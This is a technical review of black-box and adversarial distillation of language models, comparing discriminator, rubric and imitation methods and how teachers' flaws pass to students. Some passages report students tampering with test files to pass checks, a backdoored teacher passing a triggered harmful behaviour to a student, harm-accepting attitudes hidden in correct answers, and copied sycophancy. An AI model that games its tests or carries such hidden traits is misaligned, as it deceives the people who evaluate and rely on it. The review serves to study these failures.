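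Asking the stronger model to grade the student's answers also reveals more to the provider, because a stream of such requests is easy to recognise. Anthropic cited requests of this kind in its accusation against DeepSeek. Training that depends on these grades stops if the provider closes the account or retires the model partway through.

An open teacher avoids these problems. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as both teacher and marker, ROPD averaged 45.9% in the four competitions, while the best method that used the same teacher's probabilities averaged 35.3%. Despite the marking, ROPD took only 5.5 hours to match the best AIME score of standard probability-based distillation, which took 34.4 hours. So a teacher's marks can be more useful than its probabilities, at least where answers are right or wrong.

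### One score per answer or one per step

In the earlier train example, a discriminator that scored each step could penalise the "90" without penalising the sensible multiplication after it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares discriminators for reasoning that score only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token.

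Their discriminator's positive examples are the expert's solutions and any student solutions that reach the same final answer. Its negative examples are student solutions that reach a different answer, and expert solutions into which the researchers have inserted errors. Both groups contain text by both writers, so style is less useful for telling the groups apart.

They trained three students on school maths (GSM8K), science and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and medicine (MedReason). These are the average percentages of correct answers across the three students:

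| Test | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.1 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 64.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.7 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| MedReason | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 70.3 |

More detailed scoring did worse on all three tests. The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where accuracy was 85.8% with last-token scores and 38.4% with a score for every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward. In some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy didn't.

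The experiment doesn't settle whether steps should get their own rewards, because the students never received any. In all three versions, the researchers averaged the token scores over the answer and gave every token the same advantage. A solution with one terrible step and several good ones could therefore get the same reward as a mediocre solution, and the steps around the "90" would still share its penalty. The results show that an average of many token scores is a less reliable reward than one score for the finished answer. They don't test rewarding each token based on its own score and the scores of later tokens, as white-box distillation can.

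Last-token scores beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of student and test, but the large gains on GSM8K may not mean that the student improved. Qwen's developers had reported about 92% on that test for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the student started near that level, fine-tuning on human-written solutions made it much worse, and training with last-token scores also made it worse, but by less.

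Step-level scores were more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in the discriminator's score. When the discriminator scored every token, the drop fell within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the student, compared with about 12% by chance. The headline figure of 86% comes from scoring only every fifteenth token, where chance would give 56%. The discriminators had also trained on solutions with inserted errors, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

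One can also use the discriminator's scores to choose among finished answers. When each student wrote 16 solutions and the discriminator picked one, accuracy was higher than with a random pick in 26 of 27 cases, usually by less than 7 points. This method doesn't change the student's weights, so it introduces no new reward hacking, but the student must write 16 answers to every question.

### Video and robot control

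A single score for a finished output can guide the steps that produced it, so the steps don't need separate scores. Luo and colleagues train students that generate video by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. They give the discriminator only finished clips from the student and from the teacher, a commercial video model. They then add noise back to the student's clips and train the student, at each noise level, to move towards the high-scoring clips and away from the low-scoring ones.

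The study compared this with adversarial training on finished clips alone. On a group of measures related to motion and physics, its two students scored 87.6 and 88.5, compared with 83.8 and 83.1 for the simpler method. Fine-tuning on the teacher's clips lowered both students' scores to well below their starting points. The study used only 200 physics prompts. One of its other measures of motion comes from the same model used to initialize the discriminator, so that result isn't independent.

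*TAD* is closer to step-level feedback. The student is a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. Once every eight actions, the discriminator compares the arm's joint positions with those in a fixed set of teacher recordings. The best student put the object on the plate at some point in 76.6% of trials, up from 26.2%, and had it there at the end in 58.6%. A student with access to the teacher's probabilities reached 81.6% and 59.4%, using a fifth as many practice runs and less than a tenth as many training passes over them.

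As in Fanconi and colleagues' work, the study adds up each run's scores and gives every action in the run the same advantage. Its discriminator's input also covers only the arm, so it can't detect whether the object is on the plate. In one trial, the student placed the object correctly, then picked it up again and took it away. The evidence comes from one task and, apparently, one training run per setting.

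Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of feedback in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*. A discriminator scores each of the student's actions, and a model learned from the same demonstrations proposes a better action for each situation the student reaches. They report that the two together did better than either alone. The nearest equivalent for text would be to send a half-finished student answer to the API and train on the teacher's continuation, which again requires querying the teacher during training.

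### Language agents that act over many steps

None of the language studies compared here trains an agent that searches the web, edits files or calls other software over many turns. Fanconi and colleagues tested single answers to maths, medical and science questions, and list long tasks as one limitation of their work. The robot results are the nearest evidence, since a robot's early actions also change what it faces later. They show that stored recordings can be enough to improve a student that acts for itself, but the discriminator in that work judged joint positions, so the results are weak evidence about a discriminator that reads transcripts.

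A discriminator that reads an agent's whole transcript could recognise the student without judging any of its decisions. For example, if a coding agent opens the wrong file in its first step, everything the software returns from then on differs from the teacher's transcript, and the discriminator could identify the student from the file's contents. Scoring only the agent's own messages would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the messages refer to what the agent has read. Before relying on the discriminator's scores, a developer should check that they rise with the share of tasks the agent completes.

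### Which method to try first

| Situation | Try first | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, stored teacher answers, small budget | SeqKD, then SODA | About a tenth of GAD's training time, with similar reported scores | Nobody in these studies reran GAD and SODA side by side |
| The student should resemble the teacher as closely as possible | GAD with the repairs described earlier | Its ideal discriminator stops pushing once the two models match | Real runs stop well short of a match |
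| Hard problems with right answers, and a teacher one may keep querying | An overall mark, then rubrics if the budget allows | Far larger gains than GAD in mathematics | API cost, permission, and the teacher's own errors |
| The same problems, with an open teacher | Rubrics, with the open model as marker | Beat training on the same teacher's probabilities | Evidence mainly from competition maths |
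| The same problems, with stored solutions only | A discriminator that scores the last token and learns from answer agreement | Beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases | No direct comparison with GAD, and possible losses against the untrained student |
| Finding where a solution goes wrong | A discriminator that scores every token, kept out of training | Located inserted errors far more often than chance | Natural errors may be harder to find |
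| An agent that acts over many steps | A small trial on tasks with a clear test of success | Stored recordings were enough in one robot task | Little here carries over directly to language agents |

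## Checking which of the teacher's flaws were copied

A discriminator rewards answers that resemble the teacher's, whether or not those answers are right. If the teacher is confidently wrong, the student scores higher by repeating the error than by answering correctly. The student also scores higher by copying the teacher's bad habits, such as flattering the user or stating guesses as facts.

In practice, discriminators miss some differences between student and teacher, and small students can't copy everything, so some flaws should pass to the student more easily than others. Chi and colleagues evaluated their GAD students with GPT-4o scores and human preferences, but didn't test separately for factual errors, refusals, bias or calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Most of the evidence therefore comes from students trained without a discriminator.

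### When the wrong answer earns more

Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but the teacher says 1934 in 90% of its answers. The student starts out better informed and says 1932 in 70% of its answers. By the formula that Ma and colleagues derive, the ideal score is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, leaving out the constant:

| Answer | Teacher | Student | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
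| 1932 (correct) | 10% | 70% | −1.95 |
| 1934 (wrong) | 90% | 30% | 1.10 |

If the student writes six correct answers and two wrong ones, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one −0.58. Training therefore makes the error more frequent until the student writes 1934 as often as the teacher does.

These results depend on the teacher's confidence. If the teacher had output each year half the time, the gap between the two scores would have been 0.85 points instead of 3.04, and the student would have stopped at 50%.

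SeqKD has the same target, since its loss is also lowest when the student matches the teacher. Imitation can still improve the student overall. Suppose the teacher answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the student 60, including four that the teacher gets wrong. A perfect copy of the teacher would gain 34 correct answers and lose those four. The losses are limited to questions that only the original student answered correctly, and an average score would hide them.

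### Which flaws the student is likely to learn

The bridge question's stored answer appears in only 16 of the 3.2 million comparisons in GAD's adversarial phase, so the discriminator could hardly learn that date except by memorising it. But if a third of the teacher's answers state a guess as fact, that habit appears in over a million comparisons. So the student is more likely to learn to sound certain when guessing than to learn any one wrong date.

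The discriminator also has to be able to detect the flaw. It starts as a copy of the student, so it may miss a wrong date or an error in a difficult proof. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs, using human programmers' fixes as demonstrations. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the student learned to make small edits, as the programmers did, but its fixes didn't become more accurate. It is much easier to recognise a small edit than a correct one. If the discriminator can't recognise subtle features of the teacher's reasoning, the student won't learn them from it, whether they are errors or correct steps.

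Finally, the student has to write the flawed answer sometimes, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the student samples. GAD's warm-up makes this more likely, since it fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers, including the errors.

Training on the student's own answers can amplify flaws that the teacher rarely shows. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that developed GRGC) used a Qwen3-4B teacher's probabilities to score a 1.7-billion-parameter student's maths solutions. After training, 99.4% of the student's solutions ran to the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's own solutions. The teacher seldom wrote repetitive text, but it gave such text high probabilities once the student had started it, perhaps because repetition is easy to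 predict.

This failure probably doesn't occur in GAD, because its discriminator keeps training on the student's latest answers. Starting from a fine-tuned student, as GAD does, also prevented the collapse. Still, the result is a good reason to test students for faults that their teachers don't have.

### Rare errors and common ones

Mode-seeking could remove the teacher's rare flaws and amplify its common ones. Suppose a small student can learn only one consistent way of handling a certain kind of question. If the teacher handles it that way with probability $p$, the student's reverse KL is $-\log p$, which is 0.11 for something the teacher does 90% of the time and 2.30 for something it does 10% of the time.

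Such a student would drop an error that the teacher makes in 10% of cases, but it would always make an error that the teacher makes in 90% of cases. Bias could grow in the same way. If the teacher gives the engineers in its stories men's names 70% of the time, the student might always do so, even though no single story would look wrong.

### Copied style

The clearest evidence of copying concerns style. Chi and colleagues compared word overlap and found that the SeqKD student matched the teacher's wording more closely than the GAD student did but got a lower judge score. However, shared word sequences may be a poor way to detect a teacher's influence.

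*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's text in tasks such as summarisation and question answering. Similarity in word sequences was unreliable on its own. Grammatical patterns were more informative, because students picked up the sequences of parts of speech that their teachers tended to use, such as adjective, noun, preposition. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports a similar result from searching students' answers to new prompts for the ten patterns most characteristic of each candidate teacher. Students reproduced their own teacher's patterns more than those of other candidates, even after the researchers had removed formatting markers left over from training.

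Wadhwa and colleagues studied ordinary distillation. Applying their measurement to GAD and SeqKD students would more directly test Chi and colleagues' claim that GAD captures the teacher's overall style.

Copying a teacher's style is often the goal, but it becomes a problem when the student sounds as competent as the teacher but isn't, because users then have less reason to doubt its wrong answers. This may have happened with the small student whose judge score rose after GAD while its maths got worse.

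### Imitating an imperfect teacher for too long

A student can keep getting closer to the teacher while moving further from the truth. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this *teacher hacking*. To measure it, they used a 3-billion-parameter "oracle" model whose answers they defined as the truth. They fine-tuned a smaller teacher and a still smaller student on some of the oracle's answers, then distilled the teacher into the student and tracked the student's distance from the teacher and the oracle.

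In the main experiment, a 250-million-parameter student learned to summarise news articles from an 800-million-parameter teacher, with one stored answer for each of 200,000 prompts. Over 50 passes, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, even on prompts held out of training, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the rise, because an overfitted student would have imitated the teacher less well on the held-out prompts.

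The problem didn't appear within the first one to three passes, or when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every batch. When the student wrote the answers for 10% of batches, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the problem disappeared.

When the number of stored answers was fixed, using more prompts worked better than collecting several answers to each of fewer prompts, though the choice made almost no difference in translation. This supports GAD's choice of 200,000 prompts with one answer each. When the set of prompts was fixed, collecting two or three answers to each helped.

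These results are somewhat reassuring for GAD, because it makes three passes and its student writes new answers throughout the adversarial phase, but the setups differ. Tiapkin and colleagues had the teacher's probabilities, so every new student answer gave them new information about the teacher. In GAD, all the information about the teacher comes from the stored corpus, however much the student writes. A discriminator that memorises parts of that corpus could reward accidental features of the teacher's answers. Tiapkin and colleagues also used T5 models, which are much smaller and older than GAD's students, and didn't test a learned discriminator. Teacher hacking seems unlikely at GAD's usual three passes, but it is worth checking for in much longer training.

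Avoiding teacher hacking doesn't protect the student from the teacher's own errors, since a perfect copy is as far from the truth as the teacher is. If the student starts closer to the truth than the teacher, as in the bridge example, imitation can make it worse from the first training step.

### Traits hidden in correct answers

Some traits pass to a student through text that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning*. They induced a liking for owls in a model, had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model or closely matched ones, so a Qwen or Llama student of GPT-5-Chat would seem to be protected from it.

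An experiment in *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) makes that protection look less dependable. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when this served its goal, and another to avoid such risks. Both copies then answered the same science and maths questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could solve. They then fine-tuned students with different base models, each on one teacher's answers.

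The students then took ManagerBench, which asks a model running an operation to choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. In another experiment, the students wrote their own answers to similar questions and learned only from the teacher's probabilities for them. These are the percentages of scenarios in which the students avoided harm:

| Student | How it learned | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
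|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 28.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Own answers, scored by the teacher | 28.4 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Own answers, scored by the teacher | 33.4 | 42.5 |

Tang and Yen found a weaker effect with Mistral teachers, whose Granite students barely differed. They had trained the teachers to have opposite attitudes, so the gaps show what can pass to a student but don't measure how much typically passes.

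The last two rows matter most for GAD because they show that students can acquire a trait from scores alone, without ever training on the teacher's text. An ideal discriminator would supply the same signal as those probabilities. A real one might fail to detect it, since the two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions, or six or seven tokens in an answer of GAD's typical length. But GAD's warm-up is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, so the student could acquire a trait then even if the discriminator never detected it. Tang and Yen didn't train any students adversarially, so it is unknown whether the adversarial phase would strengthen or weaken such a trait.

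### Refusals can look normal

Standard refusal tests would not have revealed the difference between Tang and Yen's students. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, and the students' scores on them did not rank consistently by teacher. A model can apparently refuse to help with a crime as reliably as before and still become more willing to put people at risk for the sake of its own task.

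Song and Zheng describe a more extreme case, in which researchers gave a teacher a *backdoor* that made it behave harmfully when a prompt contained a certain trigger. They then included the trigger in some of the distillation prompts. The student learned the harmful behaviour, but it also got better at refusing harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger. The attack required both a compromised teacher and poisoned prompts, so it doesn't suggest that backdoors arise by accident. But better refusal scores don't prove that a student is safer.

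### Invented facts, flattery and bias

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. Some of the new answers were fluent but false or incoherent, which the paper attributes to overconfidence that the teacher acquired during reinforcement learning and passed on. In others, the student reached the right answer, rechecked it unnecessarily and switched to a wrong one. The researchers read a set of examples and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find similar ones. These examples show that such failures happen, but they are weaker evidence that the teacher's overconfidence caused them.

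Access to the teacher's probabilities may make a student more factual. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) argues that students invent fewer facts when they learn from the teacher's full distribution, because a single chosen word doesn't show how unsure the teacher was. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) reports small gains from taking the teacher's confidence into account. A small GPT-2 student scored 21.0 out of 100 for factuality instead of 19.5, as graded by GPT-5-Mini. An API customer who sees only text can't use either approach, and neither study concerns adversarial distillation.

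GAD should easily copy sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the teacher often praises the user's question, the discriminator can detect this from a single answer, and the student probably already does it sometimes. Social bias is harder to detect because it may show up only as a pattern across many prompts. These are predictions from how GAD works, and a developer would have to test them.

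### Filtering the answers or mixing teachers

An obvious first step is to remove the teacher's wrong answers, though this works only for questions with a known or checkable answer. If the teacher solves a problem on 70% of its attempts, at least one of four samples will be right 99% of the time, so the developer can usually keep the prompt and a correct answer. The extra samples require more API calls.

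Filtering a teacher's answers for correctness doesn't remove its general tendencies. Tang and Yen's student models picked up their teachers' attitudes to harm from correct answers alone. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't prevent this, and sometimes added the rewriting model's own tendencies.

Tang and Yen had more success leaving out the few positions where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Compared with leaving out the same number of random positions, this reduced the gap between the students by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, with little change in accuracy on other questions. However, finding those positions requires a second teacher with the opposite trait and both teachers' next-word predictions on the same text.

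Correcting the students afterwards helped only partly. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples backfired, making them less harm-avoidant. Preference optimisation made them more harm-avoidant, but even after the same treatment, the harm-accepting teacher's student was still less harm-avoidant than a student of the unmodified teacher.

Another option is to collect answers from several teachers. If three teachers give the wrong year for the bridge in 90%, 20% and 10% of their answers, the wrong year appears in 40% of a corpus drawn equally from all three. The correct year is then more common, so a mode-seeking student would tend to learn it. This wouldn't help with errors the teachers share, and teachers that learned from similar data or from one another probably share many. The main GAD experiments used one teacher per student, so they don't show whether using several helps.

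### Rewarding likeness only when the answer is correct

Damani and colleagues combine the discriminator with a check of the answer, such as running a program's tests. In their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), the reward is

$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(y).$$

The first factor is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is one of the demonstrations. An answer that fails the check therefore gets zero reward, however high $D(y)$ is.

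In the bridge example, an ideal discriminator of this kind would give the correct year a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125, which is low because the teacher rarely outputs that year. The wrong year would score 0 because it fails the check. With six correct answers and two wrong ones, GRPO's advantages are +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one, so training makes the student more likely to give the correct year.

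Multiplying GAD's own score by the check wouldn't work. The correct year's ideal score was −1.95, so it would still score below the wrong year, which would get 0. Damani and colleagues require a positive reward for this reason. GAD could instead use the discriminator's estimated probability that the student's answer, rather than the stored one, is the teacher's. That probability is always above 0.

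VARL was tested on three tasks, two of which, bug fixing and story writing, used human demonstrations. On bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small, like the programmers'. A student trained on the tests alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole programs.

The third task is the closest to distilling a flawed teacher, because its demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini. The student had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, then return both its solution and the file that tests it. It could pass by tampering with the test, and 10% of the demonstrations contained such tampering. With VARL, the student went from genuinely solving 20% of the puzzles to 60%, and it cheated about 1% of the time. Students trained first on the demonstrations and then on the test result alone cheated more than 96% of the time.

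In this task, the discriminator made up for a flawed check. Cheating answers passed the check, but once the student cheated much more often than o4-mini had, the discriminator could recognise those answers as the student's. An exact copy of o4-mini would have cheated 10% of the time, but the student dropped most of this uncommon flaw. If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, the check and the discriminator would both have rewarded it.

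Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked about as well for bug fixing but much worse for the number puzzles, because a cheating answer still earned the full reward for passing.

The discriminator's input also affects which habits the student copies. In story writing, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the student's stories swung between long and short during training. Training was steadier when Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. A developer could similarly keep an unwanted teacher habit out of the discriminator's input, but the student would still learn it during the warm-up unless the developer also edited the training answers.

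The gate is most useful for maths, code and questions with known answers. It can't check most advice, and it wouldn't have stopped the transfer that Tang and Yen found, because their teachers' answers were all correct.

### Testing before and after distillation

Four models should take the same tests: the teacher, the untrained student, the SeqKD student and the adversarial student. The untrained student's results show which flaws the student had before training, and the SeqKD student's results show which ones plain imitation adds.

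| Property | What to test | Evidence that the flaw came from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Questions with known answers, including common misconceptions and some that have no answer | The student now gives the teacher's particular wrong answers |
| Calibration | Ask for a confidence level with each answer, and compare it with accuracy | The student's confidence moves towards the teacher's while its accuracy doesn't |
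| Refusals | Harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and choices between a goal and human safety | The student refuses or accepts the same kinds of request as the teacher |
| Bias | Pairs of prompts that differ only in a name, sex or nationality, with many answers to each | The student treats the two versions differently in the same direction as the teacher |
| Sycophancy | The same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion | The student gives way on the same kinds of question as the teacher |

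Factual errors are the easiest to trace. One can count how often each trained student repeats the teacher's error on questions that the student got right before distillation and the teacher got wrong. On 200 such questions, for example, the SeqKD student might repeat the teacher's error on 50 and the adversarial student on 80, while each makes a different error on 20. Adversarial training would then have copied more of the teacher's mistakes. If the different errors had increased instead, the student would probably have been forgetting what it knew.

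The student's calibration needs its own test even if the teacher is well calibrated. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) points out that distillation introduces its own distortions, so a student's uncertainty can differ from its teacher's. If the teacher claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, a student that copies its tone but not its knowledge will be overconfident. A student that claims 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

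Testing a copy of the student saved at the end of the warm-up also helps, because it shows what the adversarial phase changed. The separate SeqKD student doesn't show this, since it usually trains for longer and at a different learning rate. If a flaw is already present after the warm-up, the developer should look first at the teacher's answers. If it appears only later, the discriminator's scores are the more likely cause, and the developer can check this by scoring pairs of answers with and without the flaw to see whether the flawed ones score higher.

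## What text-only imitation cannot transfer

A student would miss some abilities of even a flawless teacher, for four reasons. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the student already writes sometimes (*reach*). A small model can learn only so much (*capacity*). The corpus covers only the prompts that somebody sent (*coverage*). Many providers show the teacher's answers but not its reasoning (*hidden reasoning*). Adversarial training mainly eases the capacity limit, because it lets the student concentrate on answers it can manage. It helps much less with coverage and hidden reasoning, and it makes reach a bigger problem than it is in SeqKD.

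### What the first ChatGPT imitators learned

By early 2023, several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained students with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

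But on tests with right answers (exam questions, programming tasks and factual questions), the students did no better than before training, and sometimes worse, however much of this text they had learned from.

The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time. After imitation training, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the best imitation model explained how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another. It copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was wrong.

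Gudibande and colleagues advised developers to improve the base models they start from instead of collecting more imitation data, since larger base models did raise the test scores. They acknowledged that they had tried only supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning with the proprietary model's help might do better. GAD uses reinforcement learning, but its main evidence, including the 14-billion-parameter student's parity score, also comes from judges rating chatbot answers.

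### Answers the student never writes

The student can learn a lot from a rare good answer, but most of GAD's groups of eight answers won't contain one. An answer that the student gives 1% of the time has about a 7.7% chance of appearing in a group, and one that it gives 0.1% of the time has about a 0.8% chance. Each prompt gets two groups over the adversarial phase, which raises the chances to 15% and 1.6%. When a group contains one good answer and the other seven score equally badly, GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

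This matters more for answers to particular prompts than for general habits. A habit that shows up in 0.1% of the student's answers appears about 3,200 times in the adversarial phase, enough for training to reinforce it, but the key step in one difficult proof might never appear.

Penalising wrong answers doesn't solve the problem. As Song and Zheng explain, penalising a token raises the raw scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already have. In the train example, suppose the student gives "90" a probability of 40%, "75" a probability of 20%, and the correct "80" only 0.1%. Penalising "90" then raises the raw score of "75" 200 times as much as that of "80". A white-box teacher's full distribution would show that "80" is the better choice, but GAD's single score doesn't.

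SeqKD avoids this limit because it trains the student on the teacher's answer even if the student would never have written it. GAD's warm-up is a round of SeqKD, so it has the same benefit. If the warm-up raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of that answer appearing in a group of eight samples rises from 0.8% to 34%, and the adversarial phase can then make the answer more likely still.

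In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui and colleagues tested whether training a student on its own answers lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. They used a teacher's probabilities instead of a discriminator, and gave a 1.5-billion-parameter student 256 attempts at each problem from three years of the AIME. With the better of two teachers, training raised the student's accuracy on a single attempt from 20.9% to 37.1%, but its lead over the original student shrank as the number of attempts grew. They then gave the original student another 768 attempts at each problem that only the trained student had solved. After also checking solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve.

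The student may have had little new to learn from the teachers, since both were further trained from the same model as the student. The test also sets a low bar for the original student, because it counts a problem as solvable if one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. At that rate, fewer than 1% of GAD's groups would contain a solution, so GAD would probably never reinforce it.

### What a small student can learn

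SeqKD trains the student to predict every token of the teacher's answers, even when the student can't reproduce everything in them. The student may learn the parts it can copy, such as the layout and tone, without the knowledge behind the answers. Gudibande and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can teach it to guess.

GAD compares the student's eight answers to a prompt with one another. A student that can't reproduce the teacher's ten-step proof can still earn a high reward for a simpler argument if the discriminator scores it highest of the eight. The GAD paper describes the student in its toy experiment as learning the teacher's "reachable modes". Learning these modes makes better use of a small model's capacity but doesn't increase it.

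Results with s1, a set of 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, show how much the student's size can matter. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports the accuracy of Qwen2.5 students fine-tuned on the same 1,000 examples:

| Student parameters | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 billion | 57.9% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.0% | 10.0% |
| 14 billion | 79.4% | 23.3% |
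| 32 billion | 87.0% | 36.7% |

Part of the difference existed before training. Qwen's developers had reported about 55% on MATH for the smallest of these models and 83% for the largest. Test conditions may have differed, but the examples seem to have helped the largest student and harmed the smallest.

A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, an effect known as the *capacity gap*. Song and Zheng describe experiments on distillation during pretraining in which the student's size and training budget stayed fixed. As the teacher got stronger, the student improved at first, then got worse. With more training, a different teacher worked best.

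The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) fine-tuned Qwen students on step-by-step solutions from teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters. On eight of the 11 tasks where distillation helped, the smallest students tended to learn more from the smaller teacher, which is a sign of a capacity gap. When they compared a teacher that wrote short reasoning with one that wrote long reasoning, they saw signs of a gap on only two of ten tasks.

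When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once, on small test sets, so the result for any single task is uncertain. Still, a much more accurate teacher is probably a better choice than a mediocre one.

They also found that distillation usually made students worse in the maths experiments from earlier research on the gap. The earlier studies had missed this because they compared distilled students only with one another.

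*TeacherGRPO* (2026) describes the gap as largest in small students and reduces it by training the teacher before distillation. An API customer can't do this, because it requires changing the teacher's weights.

### Prompts that nobody asked

If nobody asks the teacher anything in Welsh, the corpus contains no evidence of how well the teacher writes Welsh. A corpus of single questions and answers also doesn't show how the teacher responds when a user disputes its answer.

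The False Promise study measured the effect of coverage with Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. One corpus contained broad conversations with ChatGPT, and the other contained about 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered in the style of the test. These are the students' scores:

| Training | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
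| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the targeted questions closed 7 points of the larger student's 11-point gap. The broad corpus made both students worse, even though it was much bigger. Gudibande and colleagues argue that matching ChatGPT on everything would take a corpus far closer to the size of pretraining data. GAD's corpus has roughly 66 million tokens, which is within the range they tested.

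GAD's discriminator may make a corpus somewhat more useful, because the student can apply the general habits the discriminator rewards, such as how the teacher organises an explanation, to new subjects. That might be one reason GAD beats SeqKD on test sets unlike its training prompts. But the discriminator can't learn how the teacher handles a subject that is missing from the corpus.

The direct remedy is to ask the teacher more questions where the student is weak, as Lion does by searching for hard instructions. A developer could run GAD on a corpus collected this way, though it would take more API calls.

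### Working that the provider hides

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. In one probe by *RECAST* (2026), a closed model used 9,949 tokens but returned only its final answer. A student trained on such answers gets the teacher's conclusions but little guidance on how to reason.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured this loss with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, because its reasoning is visible. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student with and without the reasoning. JEEBench contains science and maths questions from an Indian entrance exam, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy of Qwen, then Llama:

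| Training | Math500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% / 42.1% | 28.3% / 16.6% | 28.9% / 13.1% |
| R1's answers only | 61.0% / 44.0% | 21.6% / 17.2% | 25.4% / 9.6% |
| R1's reasoning and answers | 72.2% / 59.6% | 43.7% / 23.8% | 33.2% / 9.8% |

Training on R1's answers alone made Qwen worse on all three tests and barely changed Llama's maths and science scores. With the reasoning included, Qwen gained 15 points on JEEBench and Llama gained 17 on Math500, but Llama got worse at programming even with R1's full reasoning.

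Adding reasoning summaries to the training text can make the student model worse. After fine-tuning on answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a closed reasoning model, Qwen scored 68.4% on Math500. When the training text also included GPT-5.4 mini's summaries of its reasoning, Qwen scored 19.8%. Summarising may not be the whole cause, because Qwen scored 63.0% when trained on summaries of R1's reasoning in a similar style. The format of GPT-5.4 mini's outputs may have contributed.

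Researchers have had some success in reconstructing plausible reasoning from a teacher's answers, but *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) warns that a model trained to do this for one teacher may not generalise to others.

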